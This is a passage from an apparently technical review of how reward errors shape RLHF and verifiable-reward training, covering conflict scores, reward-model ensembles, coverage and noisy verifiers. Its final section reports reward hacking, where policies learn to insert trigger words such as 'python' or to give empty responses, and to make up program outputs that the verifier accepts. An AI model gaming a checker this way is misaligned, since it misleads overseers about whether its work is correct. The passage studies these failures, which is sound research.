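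This procedure would often miss the error about Australia. If each answer has a single wording and the policy gives eight responses, seven Canberras and one Sydney produce a mean PACS of 1.32, below the 1.6 threshold, even though the reward completely reverses the base model's preference. Two Sydneys raise it to 1.73. A model that gives Canberra 80% probability and Sydney 20% would pass the threshold about half the time, and one that gives them 99% and 1% would pass about 0.3% of the time. The procedure is therefore least likely to detect a wrong reward when the base model is most confident, though reward training then also has few Sydney responses to reinforce.

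Liu and colleagues tested SHF-CAS on safety and helpfulness. For safety, they used a dataset with 19 categories of harm. They fine-tuned a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on seven categories to make the base model, and trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on eight, with one category in common. For helpfulness, each model learned from a different 30% of a set of 161,000 comparisons, with a 10% overlap in prompts.

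A larger reward model or GPT-4o gave the feedback in these tests, rather than people, despite the procedure's name. The main tests ran only one round of SHF-CAS, with no limit on the amount of feedback, though additional experiments ran up to three rounds. The tests compared SHF-CAS with ordinary PPO using the original reward; RSO, which samples responses and filters them by the original reward; and a version that chose the same number of examples at random. The table gives average scores from a "gold" reward model for the runs in which a reward model supplied the feedback. Lower scores are better for safety, and higher scores are better for helpfulness.

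| Method | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, original reward | 3.92 | −2.32 |
| RSO | 2.84 | −1.02 |
| Random, matched to the loosest threshold | 2.27 | 0.22 |
| SHF-CAS, loosest threshold | 1.59 | 2.33 |
| Random, matched to the strictest threshold | −0.64 | 1.03 |
| SHF-CAS, strictest threshold | −2.90 | 3.36 |

The same model seems to have supplied both the feedback and the final scores, which would favour any method that learned its preferences. That can't be the whole explanation, because feedback from GPT-4o did about as well, with scores of −3.53 on safety and 3.31 on helpfulness at the strictest threshold.

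### How much of the gain comes from finding conflicts?

Liu and colleagues emphasise that a stricter threshold selects fewer examples but gives better results, which they take as evidence that conflicts are especially valuable to label. This doesn't explain why random selection also improved, since there the threshold determined only how many examples to label. From the loosest threshold to the strictest, SHF-CAS improved by 4.49 points on safety and 1.03 on helpfulness, while random selection improved by 2.91 and 0.81. So about two-thirds of the safety gain and almost four-fifths of the helpfulness gain appeared without selecting for conflicts.

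It isn't clear why fewer random labels should help. The small reward model may have got worse as it trained on more of them, or results may vary this much between runs. The main results have no error bars, so it's hard to tell.

The comparison at equal numbers of examples is better evidence for SHF-CAS, which beat random selection in all 12 cases (two tasks, three thresholds and two sources of feedback). On safety, the advantage was about 0.7 points at the two looser thresholds and just over 2 at the strictest. On helpfulness, it was between 1.6 and 2.3. Choosing conflicts probably helped, but we can't infer much about why from the improvement with stricter thresholds.

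The conflict scores after training are harder to interpret. At the loosest safety threshold, SHF-CAS ended with an average PACS of 0.0003 and a K-T of 0.0019, both measured against the gold reward. A PACS that low should mean that the two rankings almost coincide, but then K-T should be near 1. The policy may have started giving nearly the same response every time. Ties count as neither concordant nor discordant, so both scores would then be close to zero, and the low PACS would reflect a loss of variety rather than agreement.

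On helpfulness, PPO had an average PACS of 1.85, which requires a correlation of about −0.7 or lower, but its K-T was 0.27. These figures are hard to reconcile if both scores were computed as defined, so the gold rewards are the safer evidence.

### A conflict over length

Longer responses usually have lower log-probabilities, since every extra token lowers the total. Suppose each token contributes about −2. The four responses in the worked example could then be 20, 21, 22 and 23 tokens long and all name Canberra. A reward model that scores longer responses slightly higher could give them rewards of −1, 0, 1 and 2. K-T would then be −1, its lowest possible value, without any disagreement about Australia's capital.

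Standardising doesn't remove this effect, because the responses to one prompt still differ in length. *It Takes Two* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) therefore normalises the log-probability for length. In the example, dividing by the number of tokens gives −2 for every response, and the apparent conflict disappears.

Wording can have a similar effect. If the base model splits its 80% for Canberra evenly over ten wordings, each has a probability of 8%, less than a single Sydney response at 20%. If the reward correctly favours Canberra, PACS and K-T will show a conflict, although the base model and the reward agree on the capital. Comparing the total probability of each answer would fix this for short factual questions, but these totals are much harder to calculate for the paragraphs of advice in the safety data.

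### Who is wrong?

Neither score can show which side is wrong, even if length and wording cause no trouble. If response A in the worked example names Canberra and response D names Sydney, the reward is wrong. If the two answers are swapped, the base model is wrong. Mean PACS is 1.79 and K-T is −1 in both cases. The scores can locate a disagreement, but deciding which side is right requires other information.

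In SHF-CAS, that information comes from whoever gives the feedback, so it is only as reliable as their knowledge. A rater who thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia would confirm the reward model's error, and the next round of training would strengthen that error.

The safety experiment could at least show whether the conflicts mostly reflect ignorance in both models or complementary knowledge. Of the 19 harm categories, six were covered only in the base model's training data, seven only in the reward model's, one in both and five in neither. If the conflicts mostly reflect ignorance in both models, the selected prompts should come disproportionately from the five categories that neither model's data covered. If they mostly reflect complementary knowledge, the prompts should come disproportionately from the seven covered only in the reward model's data. Higher gold rewards can't distinguish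 these explanations, because extra feedback might help in either case.

Lu and colleagues' method can sometimes show which side is wrong, because it starts from pairs in which the better response is already known. They had noticed that beyond a certain point, improving the policy or the reward model no longer improved the results of RLHF. To find out why, they took responses from two policies to 1,000 prompts and compared the reward model's preferences with those of human annotators. The reward model disagreed with the annotators on more than a third of the pairs, even though it did well on a standard preference test. Removing the prompts that caused these mismatches improved the trained policy.

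SEAM scores the disagreement without annotators. For a prompt with a good answer, it obtains a worse one, which can be an answer to a related question, a deliberately poor answer from GPT-4 or the product of an adversarial attack on the reward model. If the reward model scores the worse answer higher, the size of its mistake counts towards SEAM, weighted by how likely the policy is to produce that answer. Filtering the training prompts with SEAM improved RLHF results by 4.5%. Using it to choose where the policy and reward models needed more training data gave a 4% improvement over standard data augmentation.

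For the Australian question, SEAM would show that the reward model was wrong to prefer Sydney, but only because someone had already supplied Canberra as the good answer. SEAM also can't detect the opposite error, where the base model is wrong and the reward is right.

### Disagreement among reward models

Developers can also look for doubtful rewards by training several reward models and seeing where they differ. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the original RLHF method of 2017 used an ensemble of reward predictors and asked people about the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) lists other uses for these differences, including penalising uncertain rewards during training and training a generator to find responses that two reward models score differently.

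Selective feedback makes sense only if disagreement is concentrated in some places, and there is evidence that it is. Banerjee and colleagues measured how far their ten reward models differed over pairs of responses. For difficult chat questions, the variance averaged 0.80 but the median was only 0.24, so a minority of questions accounted for much of the disagreement.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, use this kind of disagreement to decide which prompts need an outside label. The policy writes 20 responses to a prompt, and each member of an ensemble votes for the one it scores highest. If $p_j$ is the share of votes for response $j$, the disagreement is the vote entropy,

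$$-\sum_j p_j \log p_j,$$

which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 0.69 for an even split between two responses. AERO divides each batch of prompts into a high-entropy group, which goes to an outside judge, and a low-entropy group, which the ensemble labels itself. The policy learns from both groups, but the ensemble learns only from the outside labels, so that it doesn't reinforce its own mistakes.

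On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares responses, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with AERO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 15.3% after 31,500 outside labels. SEA, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, reached 14.2% with 45,300. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the two methods tied at 44.4%, with AERO using a third fewer labels, though this was a single run. Singhal and colleagues also tried sending prompts to the outside judge at random, at AERO's average rate. Random selection did worse at every label budget they compared, so AERO's advantage didn't come merely from using fewer labels.

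If every reward model in the ensemble scores Sydney above Canberra, however, the vote entropy is zero, and AERO trains the policy towards Sydney without requesting help. PACS might catch this error because it compares the reward with the base model, which favours Canberra. If the base model favours Sydney and the reward models are split, the ensemble might catch the error instead. If the base model and all the reward models favour Sydney, neither method requests help.

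### Is choosing what to label worth the trouble?

Other recent results are mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random selection with selection by the policy's own uncertainty in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used online direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the policy on pairs of its own responses without PPO. Selection by uncertainty brought no consistent improvement and took 20 times as long per cycle. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, one small Qwen model won 85% of comparisons with its starting point after random selection and 66% after selection by uncertainty.

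These results don't contradict AERO's, since a policy can be unsure of its answer when the reward models are not. The method that Oh and colleagues tested may also have favoured prompts that call for long responses, because it measures uncertainty by a response's total log-probability without adjusting for length. It did help Gemma-2B when a reward model trained for safety supplied the labels. With random selection, the model lost an average of 9.6 percentage points on general benchmarks, though the loss varied widely between runs. With the selective method, it lost almost nothing.

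Some papers report much larger reductions in labeling. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports matching or beating earlier methods with a sixth of the data. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match conventional RLHF with 200,000. Its method chooses pairs of responses partly by the reward model's uncertainty, but it also updates the reward model and the policy continuously and adds a small positive amount to each training signal to prevent a late collapse, so better selection can't be credited with the whole tenfold reduction. The paper's figure of a 1,000-fold reduction is an extrapolation to a million labels. As in the tests of SHF-CAS and AERO, a model supplied the feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles mistakes that many people share.

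Oh and colleagues also recorded a failure that conflict scores could miss. In one run, Gemma-2B learned from the safety reward model to give empty responses. None of its 16 test responses was empty before training, but all were after 500 steps, while its win rate according to the same reward model rose above 70%. Suppose the base model left 1% of responses empty. The log-probability of an empty response would be −4.6, far above the −40 of a typical 20-token sentence. PACS would therefore rank the empty response highest for the base model and, because the reward model also scores it highly, count this as agreement. Adjusting for length would expose the conflict, but only if the samples included an empty response. By step 500 the policy gave only empty responses, so comparing the reward with the current policy, as SHF-CAS does from its second round onwards, would show no conflict.

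## When can a correct reward overturn a wrong habit?

A policy that always gives the same response is also hard to correct. Suppose that this time the base model is wrong. It answers Sydney 99.9% of the time and Canberra 0.1%, while the reward is 1 for Canberra and 0 for Sydney. The reward can't favour Canberra until the policy produces it. If a single attempt is correct with probability $q$, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one correct answer with probability

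$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

For $q = 0.001$ and groups of 16, 1.6% of groups contain at least one correct answer. The other 98.4% contain only Sydney, so they leave the policy unchanged under GRPO. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) call these "zero-advantage groups" in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, and point out that the problems a model most needs to learn from are the most likely to produce them. Groups with only correct answers also have no effect, but that matters less. A KL penalty would still change the policy in both cases, but only by pulling it back towards the base model and therefore towards Sydney.

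Researchers call the probability that a base model gives to good responses its coverage. If the model answers "Canberra" with probability $q = 0.001$, it takes 1,000 attempts on average to produce that answer for the first time. Supervised fine-tuning avoids these attempts because the developer writes the right answer into the training text.

### The key and the hammer

The puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues show how much coverage a correct reward needs. Each locked chest comes with two tools, such as a key and a hammer. If the lock is normal, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. If the lock has changed, only the hammer works. A failed key produces the message "nothing" in both cases, so one failure could be bad luck. When 5% of locks have changed, the probability of a changed lock after $k$ failures is

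$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}.$$

The formula puts $\pi$ at 21% after one failure with the key, 57% after two and 87% after three. With one attempt left, the hammer wins with probability $\pi$ and the key with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$, so the hammer is more likely to win once $\pi$ passes 44%. The best player tries the key twice and then switches to the hammer.

In the training games, a scripted player switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$, which is why the base models matched that probability closely. Most of the base models had 10.7 million parameters. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured a model's belief as the probability it gave to the hammer divided by the total probability it gave to the two tools.

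Reward training made the models less calibrated and more decisive in favor of whichever tool earned more reward, rather than just strengthening the habit of using the key, which wins most games. So the hammer's share fell after one failure and rose after two. When the rule changes 30% of the time, one failure is enough to justify switching, and the hammer's share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. Training closed 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the base models and the best possible policy.

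In those games, the hammer was a common choice at the right moments. To make it rare, the researchers mixed in games from a second scripted player, who kept using the key until it had failed four times. In the resulting sets, the frequency of the hammer after two failures ranged from 1 in 23 decisions to 1 in 23,000. They trained 210 policies, each on 102,400 attempts. At the most favourable level, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch, but none of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 or rarer did. Training made these 90 models worse, because it kept rewarding the key and cut the small probability they had given the hammer by a quarter to a half.

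The policy also usually learned to switch tools for all of the rules or none. Each of the nine rules linked an obstacle to its usual tool. Of the 210 runs, the policy learned to switch for none of the rules in 138, all nine in 53, and some in 19. In one run, it never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something like "if the usual tool fails, try the other one" and applied it everywhere. So a policy can learn a response it never produced in training, provided it succeeds often enough with the same skill elsewhere. A model that learns to name the seat of government for other countries might correct its answer about Australia without ever having sampled "Canberra".

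### Counting successful groups

Runs with identical settings could end in opposite ways, but their odds were predictable. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated, from the base model alone, how many groups should contain at least one attempt that switches in time and wins. If problem $i$ has a success probability of $q_i$ and appears $r$ times, the expected number of successful groups is

$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1-(1-q_i)^N\big).$$

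The chance of learning to switch was about 10% with 10 successful groups, 50% with about 35, and 90% with 80.

Counting groups works better than counting winning attempts because a second winner adds little to a group. Suppose 2% of attempts at a changed lock use the hammer in time and win. The table compares two ways of dividing 102,400 attempts when 5% of locks have changed. The last row uses the curve the researchers fitted to 400 runs.

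| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems seen | 25,600 | 400 |
| Changed locks among them | 1,280 | 20 |
| Winning attempts expected | 102 | 102 |
| Successful groups expected | 99 | 20 |
| Chance of learning to switch | 96% | 25% |

In the real experiment, 9 of 10 runs with groups of 4 learned to switch, compared with 1 of 10 with groups of 256. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times each, which also meant eight times as many attempts, all 10 runs learned to switch. Repetition helped even when the number of groups stayed the same, because the chance of success on a problem grew as the policy trained on it.

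The count also explains the 90 failures, because at a rate of 1 in 232, the original budget was too small to produce enough successful groups. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch, close to the 15.1 predicted by the fitted curve. Restarting from the base model lost progress. One long run succeeded for 9 of 10 base models, but when the same total budget was split into eight short runs, at least one succeeded for only 3 of 10.

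Changing the training recipe shifted the threshold but did not make the count of successful groups any less useful. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation raised the number of successful groups needed by about half, as did adding a KL penalty with β = 1. A lower learning rate could double or triple the number. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 and 85 million parameters.

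That is still tiny by current standards, and the games use a fixed template with 108 possible tokens. The figure of 35 is specific to this puzzle and this recipe. The researchers also tried OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model, but couldn't run reward training on it. Even its final version won only 60% of games with normal locks, mostly because it replied with invalid actions. The reward was always correct, but the calculation doesn't depend on that, so a policy may well find exploitable errors in a verifier in the same way.

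### Sharpening or discovery?

These results bear on a dispute about whether reward training teaches a model anything new or only "sharpens" it, raising the probability of answers it could already give. Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If training only sharpens, the trained model should do better at $k = 1$, but the base model should catch up when $k$ is large.

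*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The base models even overtook the trained ones. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at $k = 128$. During one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

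Training can raise average pass@1 while lowering average pass@256 if it improves performance on one problem at the expense of another. Suppose training raises a model's success rate per attempt from 5% to 90% on problem A but lowers it from 1% to 0.05% on problem B. Average pass@1 rises from 3% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 56% because the model now rarely solves B. Something similar happened to the hammer in the runs that failed to learn.

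The base models' success at large $k$ seems to come from correct reasoning rather than lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest problems that the base model solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of them, at least one response contained correct reasoning. Their evidence that the trained model's reasoning already existed in the base model is more limited, because they analyzed response probabilities for only two problems.

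A correct reward can also strengthen the worse of two habits. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical data that included solutions in several formats. Reward training quickly made a single format dominant. One small model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in one format and 28% in a more accurate one, and reward training moved it to the latter. The researchers then doubled the amount of the less accurate format in the pretraining data. The new model began with a similar split, but reward training moved it to the less accurate format, and its overall accuracy dropped. The verifier checked answers correctly in both cases. Zhao and colleagues regard the second outcome as a failure, and the initial shares of the two formats wouldn't have predicted it.

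More recent work also finds a lot of sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved all of them within 64 attempts. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) compared 20 released models with their starting points on physics and mathematics. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the token limit and answering correctly more reliably. The trained models rarely solved problems that their base models had failed in all eight attempts.

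In some clear cases, models have also discovered solutions they could not find before fine-tuning. For *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a programming language for a puzzle game about sorting robots, so no model could have seen solutions in pretraining. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary GRPO made no progress when it rewarded only programs that passed every test. The researchers then added a warm-up stage that gave partial credit for each test passed, before returning to the strict reward. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of puzzles, and then its success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

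In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a model to simplify strings of symbols one rule at a time, then set problems that needed more steps than its 256-token limit allowed. On the two hardest levels, with 16 problems each, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. It already knew the individual rules but lacked a solution short enough to fit. After reward training, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts, and the researchers could see that it had learned to combine several rules into one valid step. These combined steps began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations but became more common than single-rule steps only at around 12,500, so a shorter run would have looked like sharpening. Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result with Qwen3-4B on simplifying Boolean circuits.

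Evidence from more practical tasks is less decisive. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to write formal program specifications. Within 256 attempts, the model could solve 33 of 300 problems only after reward training, and one problem only before it. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent did better with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen, but the base model might catch up if given more attempts.

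### How the count could reconcile them

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a language model gives every correct answer some probability, so the practical question is which answers it can reach with finite compute. Pass@128 samples only 128 answers per problem. A training run makes far more attempts, and successes on different problems can add up if the problems need the same skill.

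In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, each step used 48 prompts with 16 attempts per prompt, so 450 steps produced 21,600 groups. If the threshold of 35 applied, a success rate of about 1 in 10,000 attempts would give even odds of learning. At that rate, a test with 128 attempts at each of 100 problems would record no successes more than a quarter of the time, so the model could score 0% at pass@128 and still have enough coverage to learn. Its coverage before the warm-up was probably below that rate, since ordinary GRPO stalled, but nobody has measured the threshold for this task.

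The same reasoning could explain why training on mixed sets of mathematics problems mostly produces sharpening. If each hard problem needs a different idea, the model's few successes on one do little to help it solve the others. Sun and colleagues make the related point that large mixed sets leave fewer attempts for each hard problem.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, offer the best controlled evidence for this kind of reconciliation. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reward training didn't improve pass@128 on problems of that length, which the base model could already solve. Reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, where the base model sometimes succeeded, improved pass@128 on longer problems, including those with 15 to 20. In a second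 experiment, reward training carried skills over to a new type of story problem when that type made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0% or 0.1%.

Results on combining skills are harder to reconcile. Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reward training taught models to combine skills they already had. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that could do each part of a problem chain learned to solve longer chains only if their earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, reward training brought no improvement. The models in the two studies may have differed in how often they combined skills by chance before reward training. Counting how many groups of sampled answers include a correct one would test this explanation.

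### Raising the base model's chances

Developers who suspect that a model rarely produces the right response can train it for longer or raise its coverage first. In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a model partial solutions to hard mathematics problems as hints, had it write its own full solutions, and fine-tuned it on the correct ones before reward training. This raised its final accuracy on three benchmarks, and the advantage persisted when the model had many attempts at each problem (large $k$). Fine-tuning directly on human solutions worked much worse, which the researchers attribute to the model's difficulty in imitating reasoning unlike its own. They used a Qwen3 model partly because earlier work had found that Qwen2.5 models can be sensitive to spurious rewards.

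In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned each model on a teacher's solutions to just 20 problems, chosen from the edge of what the model could solve in 32 or 256 attempts, and then ran GRPO. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose 9.8 percentage points above the base models, whereas ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher supplied correct reasoning that the reward could then reinforce, so this isn't evidence that a reward alone would have been enough.

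Partial credit doesn't always help either. When Sun and colleagues tried their partial-credit warm-up on a harder family of puzzles, the model passed a few more individual tests but never wrote a fully correct program, so the strict reward had nothing to reinforce.

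## What happens when the reward accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones?

Most verifiers misjudge a minority of responses. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that a verifier accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Both depend on what counts as correct. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a verifier of final answers gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a correct guess with invented reasoning. A designer who cares about the reasoning would call the guess a false positive. In the experiments below, the verifiers check only final answers or test results.

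### How random errors weaken the signal

An error is random if the verifier makes it at a fixed rate, whatever else the response contains. Write $\rho_+$ for the false positive rate and $\rho_-$ for the false negative rate. A correct response then earns $1-\rho_-$ on average and a wrong one earns $\rho_+$. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho_+ - \rho_-,$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect verifier has $J = 1$.

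GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, so only this difference, $J$, affects training. If the policy is correct with probability $q$, the average reward is $\rho_+ + qJ$. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, a correct response therefore has an average advantage of $(1-q)J$ and a wrong one has $-qJ$. Both are $J$ times what a perfect verifier would give.

The model answers Canberra 80% of the time and Sydney 20%. If the answer key is right but the verifier makes each kind of error 20% of the time, then $J = 0.6$. The average reward is 0.8 for Canberra, 0.2 for Sydney and 0.68 overall. Canberra's advantage is therefore 0.12 and Sydney's is −0.48, compared with 0.2 and −0.8 under a perfect verifier. Training still favours Canberra, but at 60% of the strength. If both error rates are 50%, then $J = 0$ and the rewards for both answers average 0.5. Individual updates still move the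 policy, but in no consistent direction.

In the 20% case, dividing by the standard deviation weakens the signal further. The noise raises the standard deviation from 0.40 to 0.47, so the signal falls to 51% of its full strength, rather than the 60% it would be without the division.

Real verifiers differ a lot on this measure. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, so its $J$ was 0.90. A language model acting as verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, so its $J$ was 0.50.

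Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow the effect of $J$ through a whole training run. In their idealised model of GRPO, wrong answers disappear if $J$ is positive and become dominant if it is negative. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes only the speed of learning, so a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Python with artificially flipped rewards, the model went from improving to getting worse as $J$ fell below zero.

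However, a run of fixed length with noisy rewards ends with a lower score than one with clean rewards. In these experiments, Gupta and Joshi report scores at $J = 0.3$ of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with clean rewards. The formula for $J$ treats the two kinds of error alike, so it doesn't reflect the greater harm from false positives.

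With a KL penalty, even unlimited training wouldn't make up for the verifier's errors. The average reward gap is $J$ instead of 1, so the ideal policy adds only $J/\beta$ to the log-odds of the correct answer. At β = 0.5, a verifier with $J = 0.6$ raises Canberra from 20% to only 45%, so Sydney stays ahead. A perfect verifier would raise Canberra to 65%.

### How much random noise models tolerate

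Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. They reversed the reward for every response to a random share of the questions. With 40% of questions reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5% to a peak of 72.02%, close to the 75.85% reached with no rewards reversed. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

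At 40%, $J$ is only 0.2, so learning should have taken about five times as long, yet accuracy levelled off within 150 steps. Lv and colleagues suggest that responses with wrong answers often contain good reasoning, so rewarding them still reinforces something useful. Their flips were also a mild kind of error, because they couldn't train the model towards any particular mistake. A reversed reward favours all wrong answers equally, and the 150 steps covered at most 19,200 of the 57,000 training problems, so the model had little chance to see the same reversed question twice.

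Other models tolerate fewer reversed rewards. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when rewards were reversed on 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning, and it did worse than Qwen even with clean rewards.

The effect of noise also depends on whether it reverses the rewards of whole groups or single responses. Lv and colleagues expected reversing single responses to do little damage, but Gupta and Joshi cite the opposite result from Plesner and colleagues, who trained models on programming tasks. Reversing up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This may be because reversing a single reward can make the model treat identical answers differently. If all four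 responses in a group correctly answer "Canberra", reversing all four rewards leaves them equal and produces no update. Reversing only one gives that response an advantage of −1.73 and the others 0.58.

Training similarly tolerates some error in learned reward models. Lv and colleagues found that, on open-ended questions, a policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over one trained with a 75%-accurate model. A policy trained with a 65%-accurate model was clearly worse.

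### Wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes

A wrong answer key doesn't reverse the reward. It rejects the correct answer and accepts one particular wrong answer. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the keys are wrong, and on those questions a share $m$ of the policy's wrong responses match the key. If right and wrong responses are spread evenly over the questions, the false negative rate is $\varepsilon$ and the false positive rate is $\varepsilon m$, so

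$$J = 1 - \varepsilon(1+m).$$

On this account, a wrong key does more damage if it lists a mistake the model already makes. With an 80/20 policy and groups of four, 59% of groups have mixed rewards when the key lists Sydney, and each of these groups reinforces Sydney. If the key lists Darwin, which the policy names once in a thousand attempts, only 0.4% of groups reinforce it. The rest receive no reward and do not change the policy. Training on Sydney also makes more responses match the key, so $m$ rises and $J$ falls during the run.

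In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on incorrect labels, starting from a published set of the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points lower than with clean training when 10% of the labels were wrong, and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. The model trained on entirely wrong labels did no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. It beat the base model on single attempts but scored up to 6.1 points lower when both had several attempts per problem. Its responses also got shorter.

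Zhu and Kang call this process a "confirmation bias loop". The model received a 149% higher average reward on the noisy data, while the entropy of its responses, a measure of their variety, dropped by 9%. The reward reinforced mistakes the model already tended to make, so training did little to push it toward other answers.

Whether plausible errors do more damage than random ones depends on the comparison. A reversed reward accepts every wrong answer, which corresponds to $m = 1$, so it should do more damage than a wrong key at the same rate. At 50% noise, Lv and colleagues' training with reversed rewards did fail, while Zhu and Kang's model, trained with wrong keys, ended only a little over 3 points below clean training on MATH-500. At 10%, wrong keys seem to do more damage, since Lv and colleagues found results comparable to clean training at low noise levels. This may be because wrong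 keys repeat the same mistake in every pass through the data, and Zhu and Kang made three passes. The two studies also used different models and algorithms, so I wouldn't read much into a difference of a point or two.

Implausible labels can also reduce accuracy. When Zhu and Kang replaced the answers with random integers between 1 and 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model. The policy could match these labels only by chance, so $J$ was close to zero and training had no consistent direction. GRPO may have made this worse because it gives a single match in a group of 16 an advantage of 3.9, so a chance match causes a large update.

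Mistakes by human annotators can also lower a model's accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. Across five base models, training on the originals gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected versions.

### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

Some verifier errors depend on a feature of the response, such as a word or a format. If the policy can produce that feature in any response, the error rate can rise during training until the verifier accepts nearly every response.

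In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added such errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Before training, their models got about 20% of sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 right. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training.

| Verifier error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
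| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The policies added the rewarded word and also changed other parts of their responses. With "Certainly" as the trigger, a typical response opened with that word and continued with mostly correct arithmetic. With "python", the policy wrote something like a program and then made up the program's output. In one response it gave −33.054 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637. Repeating the experiment with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model produced the same pattern.

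$J$ can't explain this collapse. The "python" verifier never rejects a correct answer, so its $J$ can't fall below zero. But $J$ treats all wrong responses alike, and here a wrong response with "python" earns as much as a correct one. Rad and colleagues show that when there are several kinds of correct solution, the one that was most common at the start of GRPO training eventually replaces the others. With a verifier that accepts "python", the fake programs compete with correct solutions in the same way. They also have an advantage, because one habit earns the reward on every sum, whereas each correct answer needs its own calculation.

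To predict which triggers do damage, Egashira and colleagues used two quantities that they could measure before training. One is how often the base model produces the trigger. The other is the trigger's conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that responses containing it would have under a perfect verifier. It is negative if those responses tend to be wrong. They then trained OLMo with different three-word phrases as triggers, including these four:

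| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.033 | 68% |

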